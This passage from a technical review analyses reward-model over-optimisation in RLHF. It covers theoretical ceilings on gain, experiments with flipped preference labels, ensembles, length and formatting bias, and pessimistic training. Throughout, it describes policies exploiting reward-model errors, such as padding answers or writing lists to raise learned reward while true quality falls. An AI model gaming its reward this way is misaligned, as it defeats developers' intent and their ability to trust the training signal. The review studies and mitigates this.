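The budget sets the first ceiling. A standard inequality states that, for any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $f$,

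$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^f\big]$$

Let $P$ describe the optimised policy's choices and $Q$ the initial policy's, and let $f$ be $t$ times the chosen response's true reward above $\mu$, for some positive number $t$. The left side is then $t\Delta$. Under the initial policy, the reward of the chosen response is normal, so the logarithm on the right is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

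$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every $t$, and the right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. The first ceiling is therefore

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

The dataset sets the second ceiling. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of those are admissible for a new prompt. The labels reveal nothing about any other response, whose expected true reward stays at $\mu$. The most a policy could hope for is to find the best admissible response among the compared ones. Let $Z$ be that response's true reward above $\mu$, or zero if none of them is better than average. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so

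$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \;\le\; 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \;\le\; (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

By Jensen's inequality, $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}$ is no larger than the left side. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives the same expression as before, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$. The same choice of $t$ then yields

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$$

Both ceilings apply, so the smaller of $K$ and $\log(1+2pM)$ limits the gain. The logarithm reflects how slowly the best of many draws improves. The highest of $n$ normal draws lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, so each improvement requires many times more candidates.

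Neither argument depends on the quality of the labels. The second holds even if the policy is chosen using the exact true reward of every compared response, which is far more information than a label provides. Noisy labels don't change the ceilings, but they can keep a policy further below them.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the ceiling. Their method compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses once and ranks the responses by their share of wins. The gain then approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$ as the dataset and the budget grow. The square root inside the logarithm halves $\log M$, so this guarantee and the ceiling differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$ in the limit.

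The guarantee extends to labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, because each response is compared with every other one and the chance errors average out. However, the proof is of little use at realistic dataset sizes, because its bound on ranking errors is loose. If the scale of the label noise equals $\sigma$, the bound drops below one standard deviation only beyond about $10^{70}$ comparisons. The noise is much less harmful than that figure suggests. The proof establishes the shape of the law in the limit, but not how large a noisy dataset must be to follow it.

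### How far to optimise

In practice, the KL budget should grow with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget misses some of the improvement that the data could support. Increasing the budget beyond this cannot raise the maximum improvement.

Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, because $\log 10$ is 2.3. The KL divergence of best-of-N is close to $\log N - 1$, so the number of candidates can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The advice is less useful for choosing a starting point, because nobody knows $p$. With 300,000 comparisons, $\log(pM)$ is 12.6 nats if $p = 1$ and 8.0 nats if $p = 0.01$. A limit that suits best-of-N also doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, which uses more KL divergence for the same improvement. Developers therefore still have to find the peak by testing.

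### What it takes for true reward to fall

The theory itself predicts that the true reward levels off and never falls. In the proofs, the learned reward of a response is its posterior mean, which is the average true reward it could have given everything in the dataset:

$$\hat r(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[r^*(y) \mid \text{all labels}\big]$$

Suppose the learned reward is the posterior mean, the shrunken estimate that removes the optimizer's curse. Then any policy that depends on the labels has equal true and learned rewards when averaged over possible datasets. A larger budget only adds policies to choose from, so the highest attainable learned reward cannot fall, and neither can the average true reward of the policy that attains it. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than $\log M$ risks over-optimisation, but they base this warning on experience with actual reward models, and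 their theorems do not imply it.

Stronger optimisation can lower the true reward only if, somewhere on the learned reward's scale, responses with a higher learned reward are worse on average. For the reference policy's responses to one prompt, let $g(s)$ be the average true reward of those with learned reward $s$. Raising $N$, or weakening the KL penalty in the exact solution, moves probability towards higher values of $s$. If $g$ never decreases, this shift cannot lower the average true reward. Exaggerated scores alone therefore cannot cause a fall, because they leave the order of responses unchanged.

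Chance errors produce this pattern when the fit does not account for how much evidence supports each score. Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and people compare each of two responses with an opponent whose reward is known to be 0. The first response wins its only comparison, and the second wins 73 out of 100. The usual correction, which adds half a win to each side, gives the first a score of 1.10 and the second 0.98. It therefore ranks the first response higher, even though their posterior means are 0.41 and 0.96. If many of the highest scores come from such luck, $g$ turns down at the top of the scale.

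Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their own experiments mainly to a different failure, in which the policy's responses become unlike the reward model's training data as optimisation continues. If longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, even though extra length adds nothing beyond some point. More comparisons of ordinary answers would not correct this, because none of them would include an answer long enough to pass that point.

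### The law tested on reward models

Aouad and colleagues tested their law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model from the Nemotron family. The learned rewards came from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 chat prompts, a 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses, which they split into 300 separate pairs. They kept 300 comparisons per prompt and enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so the reward models trained on anywhere from 600 comparisons (two prompts) to 300,000 (all 1,000 prompts).

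To measure the peak, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, computed the average gold reward of the best of $N$ for values of $N$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average. They repeated the measurement with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses by the exponential of the learned reward, as the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective does. They then fitted $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to the peaks. The table gives the share of the variation each fit explains ($R^2$).

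| Reward model | Labels | Best-of-N | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | clean | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | clean | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | clean | 0.972 | 0.970 |

Extra data brings steeply diminishing returns under this law. Increasing the dataset 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. The measured peak need not rise by the same percentage, because the fitted formula has a free constant, $a$.

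The experiment firmly rules out faster growth. For the 0.6-billion model with clean labels, a fit in $\sqrt M$ explains 80% of the variation and one in $M$ explains 57%. The experiment distinguishes much less clearly between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$, because the two are almost linearly related over this range. At 0.6 billion parameters, $\log M$ fits as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ with clean labels (0.990) and very slightly better with noisy ones (0.954 for best-of-N). Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger models with clean labels.

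For the noisy runs, the experimenters drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model, using the gap in gold reward. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The fits were looser, with values from 0.947 to 0.963, but the growth with dataset size had roughly the same form. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy datasets need more comparisons before the chance errors average out and the pattern becomes clear. The noisy runs did not include the 4-billion model.

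The results match the theory but support it less directly than they appear to. The theory assumes that labels carry no information about responses outside the dataset, yet every response in the test was new. Each training response also appeared in only one comparison. Under the theory's assumptions, the winner of one error-free comparison averages $0.56\sigma$ above the mean. The data would not distinguish one winner from another, so the gain could never exceed $0.56\sigma$, however many pairs the dataset held. The observed growth must come from features that responses share across prompts, which the theory represents only through the number $p$. The evidence therefore supports the law better as an empirical pattern than as a consequence of the derivation. The normal distribution is also only an approximation, since the gold rewards for all four prompts that the paper examines have a longer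 tail on the low side.

The paper fits the height of the peak but not its location, so the advice about the KL budget remains largely untested. The search also stopped at $N = 8{,}192$, or about 8 nats. If the best $N$ for the largest datasets was higher, the recorded peaks are too low. Because the datasets grew only by adding prompts, the results do not show what a developer would gain by collecting more labels for the same pairs.

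### How reward error and a weak penalty combine

Dataset size matters because it affects the error that remains in the learned reward. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate exactly how much true reward a given error costs. Let $e(y) = \hat r(y) - r^*(y)$ be the error for response $y$. Write $\pi^*$ for the policy that is optimal under the true reward with penalty strength $\beta$, and $\hat\pi$ for the one that is optimal under the learned reward. Rewards enter these policies through an exponential, so $\hat\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\pi^*(y)\,e^{e(y)/\beta}$. The paper's formula for the loss then simplifies to

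$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*] \;=\; -\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}\!\big(r^*,\, e^{e/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\big[e^{e/\beta}\big]}$$

An error that is the same for every response causes no loss of true reward. The loss is positive when the responses that the learned reward overrates most tend to be the worse ones. It can also be negative: if the learned reward were exactly twice the true reward, the optimised policy would move further from the reference policy and reach a higher true reward.

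The error and the penalty strength appear only as the ratio $e/\beta$, inside an exponential. Suppose that 99% of the reference policy's responses have a true reward of 1 and an accurate score, while the other 1% have a true reward of 0 and a score of 1.5. With $\beta = 1$, the optimised policy produces a poor response 1.6% of the time. That share rises to 11% at $\beta = 0.2$, 60% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.6% at $\beta = 0.05$. If the poor responses had scored 0.75, which is still too high but below the good responses' score of 1, weakening the penalty would have made them rarer.

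The paper also proves an upper bound on the size of the loss:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*]\,\big| \;\le\; \frac{W}{\beta}\;\mathrm{SD}(r^*)\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[e^2\big]}, \qquad W \le e^{2B/\beta}$$

The standard deviation of the true reward and the average squared error are both measured over the reference policy's responses, and $B$ is the largest absolute value that either reward can take. For a fixed $\beta$, more data tightens the bound if it reduces the average error, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this to argue for averaging several reward models. The bound loosens quickly as the penalty weakens. With $B = 1$, the factor in front is at most 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ but can reach about 5 billion at $\beta = 0.1$. Since no loss can exceed $2B$, a bound that large is uninformative unless the average error is almost zero. Serious damage can also occur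 when the average error is low. In the example above, the root-mean-square error is only 0.15 because 99% of the responses have no error.

These results describe the exact optimum, and ordinary training may fall well short of it. On a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated that the learned reward could rise by at most 2.76 within about 9 nats. Best-of-N reached 2.72. The best PPO run reached 2.08, and the best run of GRPO, a related reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached 2.12. A training run may therefore exploit a given error less than the formula predicts for its penalty strength.

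Some errors remain no matter how many comparisons of the same kind people make. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a dataset in which people compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. In the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to the reward of every refusal doesn't change the probability of any outcome in these comparisons, so the labels cannot determine whether refusals should score above or below helpful answers. If the fitted reward happens to be too high for one group, a weakly penalised policy will move most of its probability to that group.

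The paper concludes that Bradley-Terry training captures only which response people prefer, not by how much, and recommends labels that record the strength of each preference. The example does not support so broad a conclusion. How often one response beats another does show the size of the gap between them, and comparing some refusals directly with helpful answers would determine the missing constant. Recording preference strength within each group would leave that constant just as uncertain.

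## What experiments with noisy labels show

The theory so far does not settle how much of the over-optimisation in real language models comes from chance in the labels. Experimenters can test this by reversing a random fraction of the labels in a preference dataset and training on the result. Most then measure how often the trained model ranks held-out pairs correctly. Fewer measure the quality of the responses after optimisation, which is a more direct test because an optimiser can exploit a few large errors in the model's scores that hardly affect its ranking accuracy.

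### Held-out accuracy

Im and Li checked their theorem on datasets from Anthropic in which a model accepts or rejects statements that express some trait. They avoided the HH-RLHF conversations because those labels already contain many errors, so the data would have been noisy even at a flip rate of zero. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs with DPO, IPO and SLiC, at flip rates from 0 to 50%, and averaged ten runs at each setting.

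Flipped labels did more damage when the two kinds of statement lay closer together in the model's internal representation. For "willingness to make acausal trades", the distance was large, and accuracy held up over a wide range of flip rates before falling towards one half. Accuracy began to fall at a much lower flip rate for "desire to remove safety precautions", where the distance was small. Models with a larger distance on this second trait were also more robust to flips. The distance was 3.3 for Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 for the instruction-tuned version of that model.

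The theorem also implies that the number of labels needed to stay accurate at a flip rate $\varepsilon$ grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ when the two kinds of statement are hard to separate. The same factor applies to a single pair of closely matched responses. Flips shrink the distance between a response's share of wins and one half by the factor $1-2\varepsilon$, while the chance variation in that share stays about the same. At a 25% flip rate, detecting the difference therefore takes four times as many labels as it would without flips. The multiple is larger for pairs with a large reward gap, because their clean labels vary so little. At the same flip rate and a gap of 3, it is nearly 18.

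Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) report results that can be used to check this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They trained reward models on 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection, with the original labels and with 25% of them reversed. The table shows the accuracy of their ordinary Bradley-Terry models on held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback and on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons from other sources.

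| Base model | Comparisons | Held-out, original labels | Held-out, 25% flipped | RewardBench, original labels | RewardBench, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 68.8% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 72.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40,000 | 74.5% | 71.2% | 75.7% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 400,000 | 76.6% | 74.5% | 77.5% | 76.4% |

On RewardBench, ten times the data removed most of the loss in accuracy. On held-out comparisons, the loss for the first model hardly shrank, from 2.8 points to 2.6. Sampling error can produce this pattern, so it need not mean there is an error that more data would not fix. With the original labels, ten times the data added 3.3 points for the first model and 2.1 for the second. If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, dividing the useful data by four lowers accuracy by about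 2.0 and 1.3 points, whatever the size of the dataset. The measured losses, from 2.1 to 3.3 points, are somewhat larger. The difference could come from pairs with large gaps, which lose more than three quarters of their information, or from variation between runs.

By the same rough calculation, correcting random errors in 11% of labels, the rate implied by the agreement between MT-Bench's judges, would have the same effect as collecting 64% more comparisons. For these two models, that would raise accuracy by between 0.5 and 0.7 points.

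Reported noise rates are not always comparable. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated each pair on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Accuracy on RewardBench stayed at about 84% when 25% of the ratings were replaced with random ones, and the model still learned something useful at 50%. But a random rating favours the other response only three times in seven, so replacing 25% of ratings reverses the preference in about 11% of pairs, and replacing 50% reverses it in about 21%.

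They also moved ratings by one level, which had almost no effect even when they did it to every rating. They describe this as robustness to systematic bias, but a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie and cannot reverse it. The experiment therefore tests robustness to annotators who use the scale too generously or too strictly, but not to a bias that makes the worse response win.

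Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of each mistake, which affects the optimised policy exponentially. On RewardBench, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model in the same study ranked 433 pairs wrongly, with an average reward gap of 3.8 and some gaps of about 20. The model trained on graded ratings ranked 282 pairs wrongly, with an average gap of 0.5. Part of this difference may come from the units, because the second method also limits the scale of the rewards. Still, reward models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in the errors that an optimiser can exploit.

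### The policy after optimisation

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) added noise to preference data for summarisation and dialogue to test how it affected the quality of a trained model's responses. They reported that raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points could lower the model's win rate by 30 points.

In later experiments, noise also harmed the policy, but often by less. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with the original labels and with 20% of them flipped. They measured quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of a reference model. The table gives win rates corrected for answer length. GAPO, their own method, gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is sensitive to small changes in the model.

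| Method | Before preference training | Original labels | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 17.1% | 32.1% | 25.1% |
| GAPO | 17.1% | 35.7% | 27.8% |

The flips removed almost half of SimPO's improvement over the starting model and slightly less of GAPO's. Three further SimPO runs with the original labels had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a loss of 7 points is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. Without the correction for length, SimPO's win rate fell by 10 points, from 34.8% to 24.6%, or about 5 points for each additional 10% of flipped labels. This is far below the 30 points that Gao, Alon and Metzler reported.

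The two findings need not conflict, because the 30-point figure describes the steepest case. In Im and Li's experiments, too, accuracy could stay nearly flat and then fall quickly as the flip rate approached one half. If accuracy stayed near 100% up to a flip rate of 35%, it would have to fall 50 points as the flip rate rose by the next 15, or about 33 points for every 10. A developer with well-separated data and few wrong labels might therefore notice almost no effect from a little extra noise, while one whose data were already close to the limit would see a sharp drop in accuracy.

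Label noise could lower the win rate by reducing the best quality that training can reach, making quality peak earlier, or steepening the fall after the peak, so a lower win rate does not by itself show over-optimisation. Cho and colleagues report quality at the end of training, when both methods were still well above the starting model. To separate these effects, researchers would need to plot true or gold reward against the amount of optimisation, using the same comparisons with and without label noise.

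In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the gold-model design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, both with and without flipping 25% of the labels. Optimising against a single learned reward led to over-optimisation in both cases. Label noise was therefore not necessary for the failure in their setting, although the noise could still have made it worse.

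### How random flips differ from real mistakes

Random flips affect obvious comparisons as often as close ones. Human mistakes are less evenly spread. Pan and colleagues argue that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Real noise could therefore be less or more harmful than random flips, depending on why people disagree.

If annotators disagree because two responses are almost equally good, a wrong label does little harm. Suppose half the pairs have a reward gap of 3 and the other half a gap of 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 5% of labels in the first group and 45% in the second favour the worse response, or 25% overall. Someone who followed each label would lose an average of 0.12 in reward per pair. If random flips instead made 25% of the labels in each group wrong, the average loss would be 0.40, more than three times as much.

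Im and Li also tested noise of this kind, in which labels are least reliable for prompts near the boundary between the two preferences. Their theoretical guarantee for random flips also holds for this noise, with a correction that is negligible for a model of ordinary size, and the experiments with Llama showed similar trends for both kinds of noise. However, they measured accuracy, which counts a mistake on a close pair as heavily as one on an obvious pair, so it would miss much of the difference in the example above.

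Concentrated noise is more harmful than random flips if most people choose wrongly on certain prompts. Suppose 60% of labels are wrong on a fifth of the prompts and 5% are wrong on the rest, for an average of 16%. If random flips had produced that 16%, enough labels would still put every directly compared pair in the right order. With the concentrated errors, a fifth of the prompts would keep the wrong order however many people gave labels. Pan and colleagues write the loss that ordinary training minimises for each prompt as the loss on the correct label times the chance of that label, plus the loss on the wrong label times the chance of an error. The second term has the larger weight where errors outnumber correct labels.

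An experiment by Cho and colleagues shows how much the pattern of label errors matters. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH conversations and flipped labels either at random or to make shorter responses appear better. The table shows how often the trained model ranked test pairs correctly. Dr. DPO is a variant of DPO designed to be robust to noisy labels.

| Method and type of flip | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
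|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| DPO, by length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Dr. DPO, by length | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 44.9% |

Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered DPO's score by one point, while flipping 10% based on length lowered it by almost twelve. The individual figures are not very precise, since DPO did slightly better with 20% of labels flipped than with 10% in both rows, but the gap between the two types is too large for that imprecision to explain. Random flips share no pattern, so the correct labels outweigh them. Length-based flips all support the same false rule, which the model can apply to every new pair.

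Dr. DPO handled random flips well, but when the experimenters flipped 20% or more of the labels based on response length, its accuracy on test pairs fell below the 50% expected by chance. This is probably because it gives less weight to pairs that the model fits badly. Once the model has learned to prefer shorter responses, those pairs include ones correctly labelled in favour of the longer response.

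Experiments with random flips can therefore overstate the harm from uncertainty about close pairs and understate the harm from a mistake that many people share.

### Ensembles as a test of the cause

Another approach is to train an ensemble of reward models and look at where they disagree. If the models differ only by chance, they should disagree most where the data are least informative. They should share errors that come from the kind of data they were all trained on. Optimising for responses that the whole ensemble scores highly would then avoid sampling error but not systematic error.

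Coste and colleagues applied this idea with reward models trained using different random seeds, which set the starting weights of the reward layer and the order of the training data. They scored each response either by its lowest rating from any model or by the average rating minus a penalty for disagreement. For best-of-N, both methods practically eliminated over-optimisation, whether the labels were clean or 25% were flipped, and improved the final gold reward by up to 70%. For reinforcement learning with PPO, the ensembles reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented the rest. Much of what the optimiser had been exploiting was therefore specific to one reward model.

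Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reported less favourable results in *Helping or Herding?*. Reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary comparisons could give very different scores to an optimised policy's responses. Ensembles helped, and they helped more when their members differed in pretraining seed and not only in fine-tuning seed. But some failures remained in every ensemble because all the members shared the same error. In a helpfulness task, for example, the policy learned to write its answers as lists.

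It is tempting to read the first result as a measure of sampling error and the second as a measure of systematic error. That reading is not quite right, because all the members of these ensembles learned from the same labels. The score that member $j$ gives a response can be written as

$$\hat r_j(y) = r^*(y) + b(y) + \ell(y) + s_j(y)$$

where $b$ is systematic error, $\ell$ is error due to the particular comparisons and labels in the dataset, and $s_j$ is error due to the member's own seed. Disagreement between members reveals only $s_j$. If a good response appears in a single comparison and the label is wrong, every member learns from that wrong label, and they may all agree that the response is poor.

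An ensemble trained on one dataset can miss the kind of error found in the three-option problems of Rashidinejad and Tian. An error that all members share could be systematic or due to chance in the labels. Training each member on separate comparisons would distinguish the two, because the chance error $\ell$ would then differ between members while the systematic error $b$ would not. However, each member would have less data.

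Chance is unlikely to explain a broad habit such as a preference for lists. If 10,000 comparisons each pair a list with ordinary prose, the standard error of the learned advantage for lists is about 0.02, even if people choose almost at random. A large shared preference must therefore come from something that persists across comparisons, such as annotators' tastes, a real link between lists and quality in the training data, or how the model generalises to responses unlike those it has seen.

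A newer experiment by Duan and colleagues found that seeds matter less, at least for accuracy. Following Coste and colleagues, they trained three-member ensembles on the original labels. Averaging the three members raised held-out accuracy by 0.3 to 1.1 points over a single model, while ten times the data raised it by 2.1 and 3.3 points. They did not optimise a policy against the ensembles, so their result does not contradict the large gains in gold reward. Average accuracy on ordinary pairs may not reflect the rare responses on which the members disagree and which an optimiser would select.

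### The preference for length and style

Random noise makes a reward model's choices more like guesses, so its accuracy should not fall far below 50% on a large group of pairs chosen without reference to that model. Consistently lower accuracy means that the error is systematic and the model has learned a rule that favours the worse response in those pairs.

RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, contains such a group. In its "hard" pairs, the worse response is longer and better formatted than the correct one. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model that Duan and colleagues trained on 40,000 comparisons ranked only 33.6% of these pairs correctly, compared with 76.4% of the "easy" pairs. On the hard pairs, its scores had a correlation of 0.49 with response length.

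The results of Afsharrad and colleagues make it unlikely that this was an accident of one dataset. They trained 36 reward models, one for each combination of two sets of human ratings, three base models and six ways of fitting the ratings. All but two scored below 50% on the hard pairs. Unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble, these models did not all share the same labels, so an error common to nearly all of them is good evidence of systematic error. Some of that error may have come from the annotators and some from pretraining.

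More data of the same kind does not seem to help much with such pairs. RewardBench's "Chat-Hard" category consists of deliberately tricky comparisons. With Gemma 2B, the ordinary reward model of Duan and colleagues scored 37.3% there after 40,000 comparisons and 38.0% after 400,000. An ensemble of three scored 38.2% and 38.4%. Flipping 25% of the 40,000 labels raised accuracy to 43.9%. This rise makes sense if the flips weakened a misleading rule and moved the model closer to guessing, but it would be hard to explain if the problem were chance. The effect does not appear with the stronger Gemma 2 model, whose accuracy in this category was near 50% throughout.

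The "Safety" comparisons in the same benchmark showed the reverse pattern. Ten times the data raised the Gemma 2B reward model's accuracy from 59.9% to 73.8%, and flipping a quarter of the 40,000 labels lowered it to 54.9%. Sampling error appears to explain a good part of these mistakes. The balance between the two kinds of error differs between types of comparison within a single reward model, so no overall percentage would describe it well.

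An optimiser can easily exploit a systematic preference for style, since a policy can add length or formatting to almost any answer. Such a preference is therefore a serious alternative to chance as an explanation of over-optimisation, but it cannot explain everything. Duan and colleagues also ran best-of-N with up to 405 candidates and no added noise, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. Of the methods they compared, selection by the ordinary reward model produced the highest learned rewards and the lowest gold rewards. The gold model was itself trained on Unified-Feedback, so it probably shared any preference for length in that data. The test therefore exposed mostly error that the smaller model did not share with a larger one trained on similar comparisons.

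### Over-optimisation without label noise

Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed over-optimisation even though every label agreed with the gold reward, as did Coste and colleagues in their condition without label noise. Correcting reversed labels therefore could not have prevented it in these experiments.

These results do not rule out sampling error, which can arise even when every label is correct. A finite dataset contains only some of the possible comparisons, and a different sample would have produced a different reward model. Suppose that long answers happen to be better in all five comparisons that involve medical questions. A reward model could learn from these correct labels that length is good in medical answers, and a larger sample would correct the error. This would explain why more comparisons reduced over-optimisation in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

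Noiseless labels are also an imperfect control for the effect of noise. They remove the error that chance introduces into the learned reward, but they also remove information about how much better one response is than another. Noisy labels carry that information because the better response wins more often when the gap is larger. Without noise, a response that is better by 0.1 wins every time, just like one that is better by 3, so the learned reward can greatly exaggerate a trivial advantage.

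An experiment could directly measure how much label noise contributes to the fall in gold reward after its peak by comparing that fall under clean and Bradley-Terry labels, with the same pairs and the same amount of optimisation. Aouad and colleagues fitted a law to both kinds of label, but it describes only the height of the peak.

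## Discounting responses the data barely cover

A response that people have rarely compared can get a high learned reward from one or two lucky labels. Pessimism reduces this risk by lowering each estimated reward in proportion to its uncertainty, so a response keeps a high reward only if enough comparisons support it.

### Rejecting a lucky response

Suppose again that people compare two responses with the same opponent, whose reward is 0. The good response has a true reward of 1 and wins 73 of its 100 comparisons. The poor one has a true reward of −1 but wins its only comparison, which had a 27% chance of happening. With half a win added to each side, the good response's learned reward is 0.98 and the poor one's is 1.10, so an optimiser would choose the poor one.

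After $w$ wins and $l$ losses, the standard error of this corrected estimate is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{w+\frac12}+\frac{1}{l+\frac12}}$$

This gives 0.22 for the good response and 1.63 for the poor one. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a lower confidence bound, which should lie below the true reward about 95% of the time. The bounds are 0.62 and −1.59, so the good response now comes first. (The normal approximation is rough for a single comparison. An exact calculation puts the poor response's bound even lower, at −2.94.)

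The protection matters more when there are many poor responses. If twenty of them have one comparison each, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one wins, which gives it an estimate of 1.10, higher than the good response's 0.98. A response needs ten wins out of ten to beat a lower bound of 0.62, and a poor response has about a two in a million chance of doing that.

Shrinkage also puts the good response first, but it needs an assumption about how widely true rewards vary. A lower bound does not need that assumption, but it understates nearly every reward. It also treats an excellent response that won its only comparison the same as the poor one that won by luck.

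### Why one good policy is enough

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a short proof that pessimism limits the loss. Let $r^-(y)$ be the lower bound for response $y$, let $y^\star$ be the truly best response, and let $\hat y$ be the response with the highest lower bound. If all the bounds hold, then

$$r^*(y^\star)-r^*(\hat y)\;\le\; r^*(y^\star)-r^-(\hat y)\;\le\; r^*(y^\star)-r^-(y^\star)$$

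The first step holds because $r^-(\hat y)$ is below the true reward of $\hat y$, and the second because no response has a higher lower bound than $\hat y$. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the bound understates the best response. Uncertainty about the other responses does not raise this limit. If the best response has few comparisons, the same argument works with any other response in its place, so the method still does nearly as well as any good response that the data cover well.

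For a policy, a coverage coefficient plays the part of this uncertainty. If $\mu(y)$ is the share of the dataset's responses that are $y$, then for a single prompt the coefficient is

$$C(\pi)=\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\mu(y)}$$

A policy's coverage coefficient is large when the policy often produces responses that the data rarely contain. Single-policy coverage requires a small coefficient for one good policy, while all-policy coverage requires a small coefficient for every policy that training might produce. In the Type I problems of Rashidinejad and Tian, option 1 makes up half the responses in the data and option 3 makes up $1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, a policy that always returns option 1 has a coefficient of 2, and one that always returns option 3 has a coefficient of 2,000. A pessimistic guarantee depends on the coefficient of the option 1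 policy. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, guarantees for ordinary DPO depend on the largest coefficient of any policy that training might produce.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) applied pessimism to rewards that are weighted sums of features. They proved that training a policy on the plain maximum-likelihood estimate can fail where a pessimistic version of the same estimate succeeds, provided the data cover a good policy. They use a bound on the error in the weights to decide how much to subtract from the estimated reward. For example, suppose responses with one feature win 700 of the 990 comparisons that test it, and responses with another feature win 8 of 10. The plain estimates of the two weights are 0.88 and 1.39, which favours the second feature. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors lowers them to 0.77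 and 0.09, which favours the first.

Comparisons only measure the difference in reward between responses, so a lower bound has to apply to the difference between a response and some baseline. Calculating this bound also requires fixed features, so the methods that developers can apply to language models don't compute a separate interval for each response.

### From a worst-case reward to a supervised term

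One alternative is to consider every reward function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best fit, and judge each policy by the lowest score that any of them gives it. Jiang and Xie describe this approach for decisions with many steps. A response that won its only comparison by luck does badly under this rule, because some reward function that fits the other labels well gives it a low score.

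Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, turned a softened version of this idea into a small change to DPO. An imagined adversary chooses the reward function $r$ that makes the policy look as bad as possible compared with a baseline policy $\pi'$, but pays a price for contradicting the labels:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\Big\{\mathcal L(r)+\eta\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi'}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\Big\}$$

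Here $\mathcal L(r)$ is the usual maximum-likelihood loss, and $\eta$ sets the degree of pessimism. Under some technical conditions, the order of the maximum and minimum does not matter. For any fixed $r$, the best policy is then the exact solution given earlier. Rewriting the reward in terms of that policy, as DPO does, cancels the KL term and $Z(x)$. Apart from a constant, what remains is

$$\min_\pi\;\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi'}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

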